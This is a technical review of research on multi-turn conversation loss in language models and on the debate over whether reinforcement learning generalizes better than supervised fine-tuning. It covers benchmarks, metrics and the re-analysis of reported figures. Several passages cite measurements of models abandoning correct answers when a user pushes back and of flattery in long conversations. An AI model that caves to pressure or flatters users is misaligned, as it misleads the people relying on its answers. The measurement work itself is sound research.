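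Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same six kinds of task on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Part of the gap between Luna's loss and the original study's 27-point average comes from the setup rather than progress, since GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original and only 19 here. Li and colleagues used temperature 0 and scored only the final output. Comparing models within their study is fairer, and Luna still lost 5.6 points less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest single-message score but lost more than Luna, so being better at the task did not guarantee being more stable.

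GPT-5.2 did much worse. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that its average on the four pass/fail tasks fell from 91 to 49, below the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini's 54.

### Three more measures

The simplest summary of stability over many turns is the ratio of multi-turn to single-turn score, $\bar P_{\mathrm{multi}}/\bar P_{\mathrm{single}}$. For GPT-4o-mini in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it is $53.6/86.9$, or 0.62. The sharded benchmark is the natural choice for measuring this ratio, and it shows when a model can't combine facts from different turns.

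The ratio can mislead researchers comparing training methods, because it also rises if training lowers single-turn performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reduce this problem by dividing the trained model's multi-turn score by the original model's single-turn score. This measure can still hide damage. After their training, Llama-3.2-3B reached 100% on it in mathematics, but the trained model's own score on the list of shards had fallen from 60.2 to 52.6. Researchers should report both scores along with the ratio.

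The two scores also need to come from the same tasks. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, compares opening requests with later ones that depend on the dialogue so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. According to the paper, this difference does not isolate the effect of depending on the conversation, partly because the benchmark's judge has no access to tool results from earlier requests. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by only 2.1 points, but it started at 57.6%, so the smaller drop isn't evidence of greater skill.

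A sharded conversation cannot show whether a model gives in to pressure, since the user never disputes an answer. For that, researchers can measure how often a model abandons a right answer when challenged:

$$\text{abandonment rate}=\frac{\text{answers that were right at first and wrong after the challenge}}{\text{answers that were right at first}}$$

The FlipFlop experiment, which Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues introduced in 2023, suits this measure. The model answers a question, the simulated user asks something like "Are you sure?", and the model gives a final answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then switches to a wrong answer on 20 of those and corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 70%, but its abandonment rate is 25%. Researchers should report the correction rate too, because a model that never changed an answer would have a perfect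 abandonment rate of 0%.

The share of tasks that a model solves in all of $k$ attempts, written pass^k, catches inconsistency between runs. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\mathrm{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a simulated customer. Suppose one model always solves the same 80% of tasks, while another has an 80% chance on every task. Both average 80%, but over four attempts the first scores 80% on pass^4 and the second about 41%. Unlike unreliability, pass^k doesn't give a good score to a model that fails every time.

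### Is the fault in the model, the user or the test?

Liu and colleagues object that the sharded test counts a breakdown in communication as the model's failure. The simulated user supplies new facts but never corrects a wrong assumption. In the physical therapy example, a real patient might interrupt to say that they have no insurance, but the simulated patient moves on to the next fact, and the model may proceed as if the patient had agreed. Liu and colleagues also consider guessing early a reasonable strategy for a model whose training rewards helpful answers more than repeated questions.

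The proposed remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the tested model then answers. Another model writes general rules to guide the mediator by comparing failed conversations with single-turn prompts that succeeded on the same tasks, using five examples per task.

| Model | One message | Sharded | With mediator | Share of loss recovered |
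|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

These are averages over the four pass/fail tasks. For GPT-5.2, the paper reports a one-message average of 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1. The mediator also did far better than simpler aids. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

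This is good evidence that rewriting works, but Liu and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because users leave out information that the model needs. Some information is missing in the middle of a sharded conversation, but by the end the user has supplied every fact. Models do almost as well on a list of those facts as on the original request, and the mediator has no other source for the details of the task. One of the mediator's rules is to collect the facts the user gave and ignore the assistant's speculation, which suggests that the assistant's replies are part of the problem.

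They also say that models of all sizes in the original study lost about 60% of their score, and take this as a sign that scale doesn't help. But the models lost about 39%, and the 60% figure seems to be the share they kept.

Li and colleagues tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its performance. They replayed sharded conversations with the user's messages unchanged and replaced every earlier reply by the model with "Acknowledged". On the pass/fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those results would probably have changed in any rerun, so the net gain of about 6 percentage points is a more reliable measure of the effect than the 51% of failures that became successes. Scores rose by 22 points for tool calls but fell by 13 points for Python, where earlier code is often worth keeping. Replacements as long as the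 original replies worked equally well in a smaller sample, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait or ask when facts were missing, and to answer as they would have answered a single message. With the same kind of passive simulated user, the models' sharded mathematics scores rose to between 92% and 100% of their original single-turn scores. This contradicts the claim that training cannot close the gap, at least on school mathematics.

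But such training could overfit to the test. If the last message always completes the request, a model can do well by learning to wait for several turns. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark that guards against this by completing the request early in 21% of its conversations and labeling every turn as answerable or not. Eight annotators checked the generated data and found that details marked as necessary often only confirmed what a model would assume anyway. After repairs and exclusions, 423 of the 504 conversations remained.

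The evidence suggests that the model is the main cause of the loss. It has all the facts by the last turn, it can usually solve the task when they arrive together, and training can remove much of the loss without any change in the user. A mediator is a useful workaround, but it doesn't fix the model's weakness. Liu and colleagues are right that the passive user makes the test unrealistic, and a user who objected early might prevent many failures. In the recap condition, GPT-4o was told that its answers were wrong and was shown every fact again, yet it recovered only half of its loss, which suggests that a late correction would be less effective.

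### What the tests leave out

Incomplete requests are common among real users. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators asked to pass on complete requests through a chat interface gave all the details only 34% of the time. But real users also change their minds, misunderstand replies and give up, and some never supply the missing fact, so a 39% drop in simulation is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations fail.

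Sharded conversations are also short. The typical request has three to five shards, and most tasks fit within 8,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about conversations that last hundreds of turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests whether models can use details from much earlier in a dialogue. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 77.2% with partial credit but 41.1% under strict scoring.

Advice, creative writing and emotional support have no answer that a program can check. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests some of these tasks by having models continue real conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6 checks each reply for undesirable behavior such as flattery. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0% of the checks, and Grok 4.7, the best of 16 models, failed 20.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages but eleventh in the longer conversations, so here too single-turn results are an imperfect guide to behavior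 over many turns. The user's messages are realistic because they come from a recorded conversation, but they don't respond to what the tested model writes, so the test can't show how a user and a model would recover from the model's mistakes.

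## The view that reinforcement learning generalizes and supervised fine-tuning memorizes

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave this view its slogan and best-known evidence in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model on two tasks, changed the rules at test time, and found that further RL raised its scores under the new rules while further SFT lowered them. Lambert considers the matter settled, writing that "RL learns transferable rules, while SFT memorizes the training data."

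Proponents argue that a model can reduce its SFT loss just by learning which words usually follow which, while RL rewards any way of reaching a correct answer.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves a version of the claim that SFT memorizes, for the task of finding paths through a network of nodes. A model trained with SFT stores how often each next node followed the current one on the way to a given destination. If the training paths include one from A to B and one from B to C, but none from A to C, the model has no count for destination C at node A, even though joining the two paths would work. Models trained with either of two RL algorithms captured the connections between neighboring nodes better than SFT models did.

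### A card game and a walk through the city

GeneralPoints is the make-24 card game that Lin and colleagues also used. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test (a test on inputs that differ in a known way from the training inputs). For example, with an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, a correct answer under the training rule is 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1. Under the test rule, the king counts as 13, and a correct answer is 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3. Every test hand contains a face card, so a model that keeps the old values always fails.

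V-IRL is a navigation task built from real streets. The model follows directions such as "turn right to face north" and chooses an action at each point. It names turns by compass direction in training but must use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT on each task, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO. In the card game, a correct equation scored 5 points, a valid equation with the wrong result scored −1, an equation using numbers that weren't on the cards scored −2, and any other invalid equation scored −3. In navigation, a right action scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1. After a failed attempt, a checking program reported the failure and the model could try again, for up to five attempts per hand and two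 per navigation step. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Test under the changed rule | Shared starting point | After more RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps the model got right. A model that gets 45% of steps right completes few whole routes, and in the image version neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

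Under the training rule, scores generally rose with more compute for both methods, except in the card game with images, where SFT never got much beyond 30% in ten additional runs with different settings. SFT failed to learn that task, which is different from learning it and failing to generalize. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists RL's in-distribution gains beside the out-of-distribution gains in the table above. In the text card game, RL added 15.3 points under the training rule and 3.5 under the new one, so less than a quarter of the improvement carried over. In text navigation, the gains were 15.0 and 11.0 points.

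Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. Training with RL on black suits raised the score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training with RL in New York raised the score on routes in nine cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The nine-city benchmark has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline is a difference of one route, from 3 to 2, but RL's gain from 3 routes to 14 is convincing.

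*MEM1* (2025) extends the claim to longer tasks, in which a model has to answer several questions over many turns. The RL model was trained on tasks with two questions, and the SFT model on tasks with one, two and three. On tasks with four questions, the RL model answered an average of 1.12 correctly and the SFT model 0.63. With sixteen questions, the averages were 1.90 and zero. The RL model's accuracy still fell, from 35% on two-question tasks to 12% on sixteen-question tasks.

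### RL needed SFT first

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run on the text card game failed. The base model wrote long, unstructured responses. In one example, it began writing a Python program to search all the combinations and ran out of space. The checker found no equation to score, so the model had nothing to learn from. The initial SFT solved this by correcting the output format.

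Too much SFT was also a problem, because RL could not restore accuracy when it started from a navigation checkpoint that scored below 1% under the new rule. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that, after a moderate amount of SFT, continuing with RL worked better than continuing with SFT.

Whether the SFT stage is necessary depends on the base model. Chu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who used a different base model, managed without it. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which initial SFT helped RL when the base model was weak and could harm it when the base model was strong.

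### Was the comparison fair?

In the main experiments, SFT trained on single prompts paired with ideal responses, while RL trained on the same multi-attempt procedure used in the test, including the checker's messages. With the same compute, RL improved the card game score under new rules by 5.99 points with ten attempts, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and only 0.48 with one. Much of RL's gain in the card game may therefore be skill at using further attempts.

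This mismatch could explain why RL raised scores above the starting point, but not why SFT lowered them below it. The starting model's only earlier fine-tuning was also SFT, and it scored 80.8% in text navigation before further SFT reduced its score to 1.3%. In a control for the card game, Chu and colleagues added earlier errors and the checker's messages to the SFT prompts, but the score under the new rule still declined. They conclude that memorization comes from SFT itself rather than its data. The control can't establish this, because it added failed attempts but kept the same single rule.

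No RL or SFT run varied the rules during training. The sentence about face cards had the same content in every training prompt, so a model could ignore it without doing worse in training. The RL models still responded to the sentence when it changed, which counts in RL's favor. But the experiment didn't test SFT with varied instructions, and when Lin and colleagues varied them, most of the failure disappeared.

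The SFT model also trained on about three times as many tokens as the RL model, all under one rule. Chu and colleagues matched the methods on computation, and RL uses much of its computation to generate responses. By their formula, a token of SFT takes $6N$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters, while a token of RL in the card game takes $6N + 2N \times 6 = 18N$.

That matters because the harm from SFT builds up over time. Jin and colleagues reran the card game and started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. These are some of their results for Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO:

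| SFT checkpoint | Old rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | Old rule, after RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| 1300 | 60.7% | 17.9% | 57.3% | 8.6% |
| 1600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 73.1% | 9.8% |

RL helped when it started from a checkpoint in the middle of SFT and hurt when it started from a very early or very late one. Its best score on the new rules, 19.7%, only matched what SFT had reached by checkpoint 100. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores what SFT has destroyed and rarely adds anything new.

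This is a good correction to the claim that RL generalizes and SFT memorizes, but it understates the benefit of RL. At checkpoint 100, the model solved only a fifth of the hands under the old rule. After RL from checkpoint 800, it did equally well under the new rule and solved more than twice as many hands under the old one. A developer who wants good performance under both rules would choose the RL model. Stopping SFT at the right moment also requires test questions with the new rule, which a developer may not have.

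These percentages come from 234 hands, so each has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 2 to 3 points. If Chu and colleagues used the same number, RL's improvement from 11.5% to 15.0% in the text card game is a gain of eight hands, which is hardly more than chance could produce. SFT's fall to 3.4% is a loss of 19 hands, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The navigation results are far too large to be chance.

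The 1.3% score in text navigation shows that the model stopped obeying the list of allowed actions. It is weak evidence for Lambert's interpretation that SFT destroyed the model's spatial reasoning. The printed routes all begin with a turn, and two wrong attempts end the episode, so a model that understood every direction but kept naming turns by compass point would fail at the first step and score close to zero. Chu and colleagues print one such failure, in which the instruction is to "turn right to face northwest", the allowed words include "right", and the model answers "northwest".

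The card game has a smaller flaw in the printed example of its new-rule prompt. The task description counts the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but a leftover line in the output instructions still counts them as 10. Jin and colleagues' printed template has a placeholder there, so the error may be in the paper and not in the experiment. If the real test prompts contained the contradiction, they would have made the old rule look correct.

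### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a different kind of generalization by training Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems and measuring how its other abilities changed. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. One SFT model learned from solutions with long reasoning, and another from solutions written with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode turned off. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

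They tested the models on three groups of four benchmarks. The "other reasoning" group covers science, programming, planning and medical exams. The "non-reasoning" group covers answering questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting invented facts.

| Average score | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
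| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

On other reasoning tasks, the paper reports averages of 45.2 for SFT with thinking off and 60.0 for RL, but averaging the individual scores gives 44.1 and 51.0. This correction reduces RL's lead from 14.8 points to 6.9.

The first SFT model is the useful comparison because it scored within about four points of RL in mathematics. It also improved at other reasoning and beat RL on the planning benchmark by 68.6 to 65.4. The large difference is on IFEval, a test of following instructions (last row), where SFT lowered the score from 69.2 to 42.3 and RL left it almost unchanged at 70.0.

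Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with a Transferability Index. For each benchmark $b$ in a group, they take the relative gain over the base model, then average the gains and divide by the average for mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{g}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{g}}{\Delta R_{\mathrm{math}}}\qquad\qquad \Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\mathrm{model}}-R_b^{\mathrm{base}}}{R_b^{\mathrm{base}}}$$

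A positive value means the other abilities improved along with mathematics. On non-reasoning tasks, the RL model scored +29.3 and the long-reasoning SFT model scored −41.2.

The size of the index means little, because a low base score inflates a relative gain and a small gain in mathematics inflates the ratio. For example, the SFT model with thinking off has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, even though it got worse on two of the four benchmarks, because its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

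Huan and colleagues also compared published models. All nine SFT models had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of six RL models had a positive one. But all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which already follow instructions well and so have more ability to lose. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on the General-Reasoner questions. The SFT version scored −56.6 and the RL version +38.9.

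The two methods also had different settings in the controlled experiment. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. RL sampled 16 responses per problem, while SFT imitated solutions from another model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the damage. Hou and colleagues used a similar design with smaller models and at first found the same gap, but it closed when they gave SFT as many responses as RL.

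The SFT models may have lost some points because their answers were in the wrong form. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a model can recognize invented facts in a text, the long-reasoning SFT model scored 2.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so ignorance can't explain the result. The model probably wrote something the scoring program couldn't read as an answer. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the SFT model produced words typical of a mathematics solution, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Hou and colleagues report a similarly low score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where a model trained by SFT on a larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. An answer in the wrong form still fails the user, but the problem is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

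RL does not always preserve other abilities either. Jin and colleagues ran 400 steps of GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B without SFT first. The model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9 to 15.2 and its score on a safety test fell from 74.5 to 6.5, although its mathematics scores improved slightly.

### Three claims under one slogan

People use the slogan for changed rules, new domains and reworded prompts, but the evidence for these is very different.

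The finding about SFT is well supported when the rules change. If every training prompt states the same rule, long SFT makes a model worse at following a different one, and RL from a suitable checkpoint does much less harm. The evidence that RL teaches a general rule is weaker. The gains in the card game were small and depended on repeated attempts, and the RL model still failed 85% of the hands. Results were much better in the navigation task, but only the name of the right action changed there.

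Huan and colleagues show that a common recipe, SFT on a stronger model's solutions to math problems, can badly damage abilities outside mathematics, while RL on the same problems preserves them. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the SFT objective from those of the solutions' source, the number of responses or the learning rate, so it can't establish that SFT itself causes the damage.

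Neither Chu and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues tested reworded prompts, and their results don't indicate whether RL or SFT models would handle them better. An SFT model that ignores the sentence giving the face cards' values fails when those values change, but it would do well if the sentence gave the old values in new words.

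## The view that the training data decide, not the method

Critics of the slogan argue that earlier experiments compared the two methods on unequal data. SFT typically used one fixed prompt or one response per question, while in RL the model generated many responses of its own. If the data caused the difference, SFT should match RL when it uses better data with the same loss.

### Frozen prompts

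Lin and colleagues tested this on Sokoban and General Points, the make-24 card game, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Sokoban, a search program solved small puzzles with one box on a 6×6 grid. Each of the 3,981 training examples paired a position with the program's next move. For the card game, each of the 10,000 examples paired a hand with a correct formula. The examples contained no reasoning, and every prompt for a task gave the same instructions.

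As training went on, scores under new instructions usually rose briefly and then collapsed. The model could have become worse at the game or stopped following the prompt's instructions, so the researchers measured instruction following separately. When the prompt numbers the Sokoban moves, any answer from 1 to 4 counts as valid, even if the move is bad. In the card game, a valid answer has to use the new card values in a legal formula. Validity was high at the start of SFT but fell quickly, except for Qwen in the card game, whose validity stayed moderate. The models could follow new instructions before SFT and lost much of that ability during it.

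A "fake" environment tested whether the models could still play but were ignoring the changed instruction. Suppose the best move is left, and the prompt says to write 3 for left. The ordinary test accepts "3" and rejects "left". The fake environment uses the same prompt but accepts only "left". A model that can no longer play fails both tests, while one that plays well but ignores the instruction fails the ordinary test and passes the fake one. Qwen scored 0% on the ordinary test and 93% in the fake environment, close to its 98% with the training prompt.

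Lin and colleagues attribute this to the frozen prompt. The sentence that names the moves is identical in every training example, so the model can't reduce the loss by using it. The model learns to map the board, which changes, to a word and to ignore the rest of the prompt.

Llama behaved the same way in both games. In the card game, it scored 71% under the training rule and 68% in the fake environment. Qwen's card-game results don't fit the explanation. It scored 61% under the training rule, about 24% under new card values and only 1% in the fake environment, so it wasn't simply applying the old values.

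### Varying the instructions

If a frozen prompt causes the failure, changing the prompt during training should prevent it. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. The model then had to read the instruction to know what to write. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the examples, so that the model would learn to think through a move before naming it. These are Qwen's success rates:

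| Training | Trained wording | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
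| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

The second row is the best evidence for the data view. The loss is the same as in the first row and the examples still contain only answers, but scores on renamed moves rise from zero to between 84% and 92%. The fake score falls to zero because the model no longer writes the old words. Llama improved by about the same amount.

Varied prompts did not make the model better at Sokoban. When the training examples gave only answers, varied prompts slightly lowered the model's score under the trained wording and halved it on the hardest puzzles. Training on worked reasoning helped with the hardest puzzles, and combining it with varied prompts gave the best results on every performance test.

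In the card game, the varied training prompts set the face cards to values such as 8, 9, or 7, 8 and 9 for jack, queen and king. Worked reasoning mattered more here than varied prompts:

| Qwen in the card game | Training rule (all 10) | All 5 | All 7 | 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61% | 23% | 25% | 6% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 70% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 95% | 90% | 90% | 86% |
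| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 96% | 93% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 93% | 80% | 87% | 80% |

The last column shows results under the rule that Chu and colleagues used when they found that SFT fails. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures reported in that study, but under this rule varied prompts raised Qwen's score by only one point and Llama's from 0% to 6%. The model has to follow a new instruction and also calculate with numbers above 10, which were absent from its training data. Varied prompts help with the first, and worked reasoning seems necessary for the second. Better data did fix the problem, but rewording the instructions was not enough.

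### Staying close to the base model

RL usually changes a model less than SFT does, so another possible remedy is to penalize SFT for moving away from the base model. Lin and colleagues tried two penalties. One was a KL penalty, as in RL. The other penalized the squared distance between the two models' parameters:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\alpha\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The parameter penalty helped in Sokoban. At the strongest setting, Qwen averaged 36% over the three renamed versions and Llama averaged 59%, compared with 88% for each model with varied prompts. It also reduced their scores under the trained wording to 84% and 77%. In the card game, it barely helped Qwen under new values, and even the weakest setting cut its score under the training rule from 61% to 42%.

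The KL penalty is harder to judge because two of its three rows for Qwen in the Sokoban table are identical to Llama's, probably through a copying error. In the remaining row, which has the strongest penalty, Qwen scored at most 1% on any renamed version. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the models on the training data, where the moves always have the same names, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's behavior when a prompt renames them.

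### Did RL get the same prompts?

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with good data matches or beats RL. That conclusion depends on how they trained the RL model, and they don't state whether its training prompts were fixed or varied. Their released code lists both kinds of RL dataset for each game but doesn't show which one produced the published scores.

If the RL prompts were fixed, the fair comparison in Sokoban is with SFT on worked reasoning and fixed prompts. Qwen averages 67% over the three renamed versions with RL and 58% with SFT, so RL looks somewhat better. If the RL prompts were varied, the fair comparison is with the fourth row of the Sokoban table, where SFT averages 98% and does much better than RL. Either way, varied prompts make SFT robust to renamed moves. It remains unknown whether they would do the same for RL.

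The Sokoban reward also made the experiment a weak test of RL's strengths. The model earned 1 point for choosing the same move as the search program and 0.1 for a different move in the right format. A position can have several equally good moves, but this reward treats all but one as wrong. RL therefore trained the model to imitate the search program by trial and error rather than to solve puzzles in any way that worked. Llama hardly learned the game under RL, reaching 43% with the trained wording, compared with 99% under SFT on worked reasoning. Its low scores on renamed moves after RL are therefore weak evidence of how well RL generalizes.

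The card game is a better test because any correct formula earned full reward. SFT with worked reasoning did better than RL there too, even with fixed prompts, although the gap was modest. RL did clearly better in one comparison, where hands had five cards instead of four. Llama solved 37% of those hands after RL and at most 23% after SFT.

For every method, the published scores come from the checkpoint with the best average over the trained and changed conditions. A developer who doesn't know how prompts will change can't choose a checkpoint this way.

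### Giving SFT as many responses as RL

Hou and colleagues examined a different inequality, the number of responses each method learns from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, covering subjects such as science, planning and healthcare. GRPO sampled eight responses per question. The researchers built SFT datasets that matched RL in four ways, counting each complete sampled response as one rollout:

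| What they matched | Size of SFT dataset | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 15,000 | One correct response for each question that the source model could solve |
| Solvable prompts | About 10,000 | One correct response for each question solved at least once during RL |
| Correct rollouts | About 39,000 | As many correct responses to each question as RL had produced |
| Total rollouts | About 138,000 | The 39,000 correct responses plus about 98,000 wrong ones |

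With the prompt-matched datasets, SFT did well in mathematics but fell behind on the other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.8 before training and 43.8 after RL. SFT on responses from the larger Qwen3-14B reached 34.9, and SFT on responses from the RL-trained model reached 38.7. The best SFT result was 40.1, from a mixture of 70% responses from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

Matching the number of correct responses closed most of the gap, and matching the total closed the rest. These are the averages with the largest datasets, for Qwen2.5-7B and for a second base model:

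| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| SFT, all responses from the RL-trained model | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| SFT, 50% from the RL-trained model | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| SFT, all responses from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 39.7 |

The scores support only a tie between SFT and RL, although Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize better. The best SFT model leads by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Each Qwen2.5-7B average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, and the researchers did not repeat training with different random seeds. They also picked the best of several mixtures after seeing the results. The share of data from the RL-trained model in the best mixture was 70% for the small datasets, 90% for the large ones and 50% for the other base model, as one would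 expect if the differences between good mixtures were mostly noise.

A tie is still strong evidence against the slogan, because the SFT model started five to nine points behind. But the benefit of more data depended heavily on which model wrote it. Increasing the training set from 15,000 to 138,000 responses raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 5.0 points when the RL-trained model wrote the responses, but by only 1.8 points when Qwen3-14B wrote them.

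The large datasets contain more than twice as many wrong responses as correct ones, and the SFT loss trains the model to reproduce all of them. Training on both kinds still gave a higher average score than training on the correct responses alone. The researchers suggest that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains good steps. Two language models judged the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of sampled wrong responses. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones, the average barely changed (43.4 instead of 43.7). This was only a tenth of the wrong responses, so the result doesn't show that correct and wrong solutions are equally useful.

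### How much of the gap was answer format?

Most of the gap between RL and SFT with one response per question comes from two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and its derivative MMLU-Pro+. The RL model scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro and 31.8% on MMLU-Pro+. The SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored about 1% on each, probably because the scoring program couldn't read its answers.

Leaving out these two tests and averaging the other ten gives a very different picture:

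| Training, one response per question for SFT | All twelve tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, all from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, all from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the other ten tests, SFT on the best small mixture already matched RL. The larger datasets may therefore have repaired how models present answers more than how they reason. The averages Hou and colleagues report for those datasets don't show whether this is so.

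Failing to present an answer in the requested form is a kind of instability under changed prompts, and the result favors RL on this point. Every RL training prompt ended with the same request to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, yet the RL model could answer MMLU-Pro questions in a form the program accepted. Otherwise the experiment provides little evidence about prompt sensitivity, because it tests whether training on mathematics transfers to other subjects and doesn't compare different wordings of the same question.

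### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include more of the uncommon ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods used in each training response, and it found 138, such as completing the square and the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common, but most were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. A dataset with one response per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and a dataset with eight responses per question covered 132. The responses generated during RL covered 137.

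Part of that increase comes simply from the larger number of responses. A method that appears in 0.2% of responses occurs about 30 times among 15,000 responses and 240 times among 120,000, so it passes the threshold in the larger dataset even though it is no more common there.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained one model only on responses that used common methods and another on the usual mixture of methods. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. The second used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. This is decent evidence that models pick up rare methods from their training data. It doesn't show that those methods explain the rise in average scores, because 68 more correct uses is a small number on a test with about 12,000 questions.

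They also proved a theorem about a much simpler model with a single attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct solutions, and $p_k$ is the share of training examples that use solution $k$. At test time, only one of the $K$ solutions works. After SFT, the model's error is

$$O(K^{-3})\ \text{ if }\ p_k\ge \frac{1}{\log K},\qquad\text{but at least } \tfrac12\ \text{ if }\ p_k\le\frac1K$$

For $K=1000$, the first threshold is about 14% of the examples and the second is 0.1%. SFT learns the common solutions well and the rare ones badly, because the common ones dominate its updates. After RL, the error is $O(K^{-3})$ whichever solution the test requires, since the reward is the same for every correct answer.

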